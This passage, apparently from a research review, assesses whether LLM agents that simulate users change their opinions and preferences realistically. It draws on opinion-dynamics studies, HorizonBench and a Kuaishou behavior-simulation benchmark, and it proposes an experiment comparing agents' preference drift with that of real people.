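Other work suggests that agents are easily moved. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each new opinion is a weighted mix of the group's opinions and the person's original one. The weight on the group averaged over 80%. At 80%, an agent that starts at −1 in a group at 1 moves to 0.6 in one round. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real data changed their opinions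 more abruptly than the same model predicts. However, people may also change their opinions more abruptly than the model predicts.

Other evidence points to too little change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models can infer a new preference from an event in someone's life before that person mentions it. The models' errors are consistent with earlier findings that they favor old evidence over new. The task resembles reflection, when a model decides whether recent events justify rewriting a profile. An agent could therefore change its position too easily in an argument and still keep an outdated profile.

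*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on predicting the actions of 200 Kuaishou users from up to three months of their histories. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, though newer models may do better. The simulated users liked, shared and bought too often, were too positive, and resembled one another far more than the real users did. Feng and colleagues' agents were also too positive, giving one star to 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% for real users. Such simulated users would probably understate both how many people reject a recommendation and how much people differ in the way their preferences change.

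Chen and colleagues also report that real users' interests changed by 0.63 from one day to the next, compared with 0.17 for synthetic users, on a scale where 1 means the two days have no categories in common. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the synthetic users come from LoCoMo, a dataset built to simulate long-term memory, rather than from agents using a recommender. The measure can also be high when tastes are fixed, as can Bae's measure for Amazon customers.

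A better test would start agents from real people's histories, give the agents and the people the same change in recommendations, and compare the direction and speed at which their preferences change. The field experiments on habits and political attitudes already provide the data on people. The agents would also need experiences outside the platform, which they now usually lack. Without these, an agent's tastes can change only in response to recommendations, whereas a person's also change when she moves house, makes friends or gets older.
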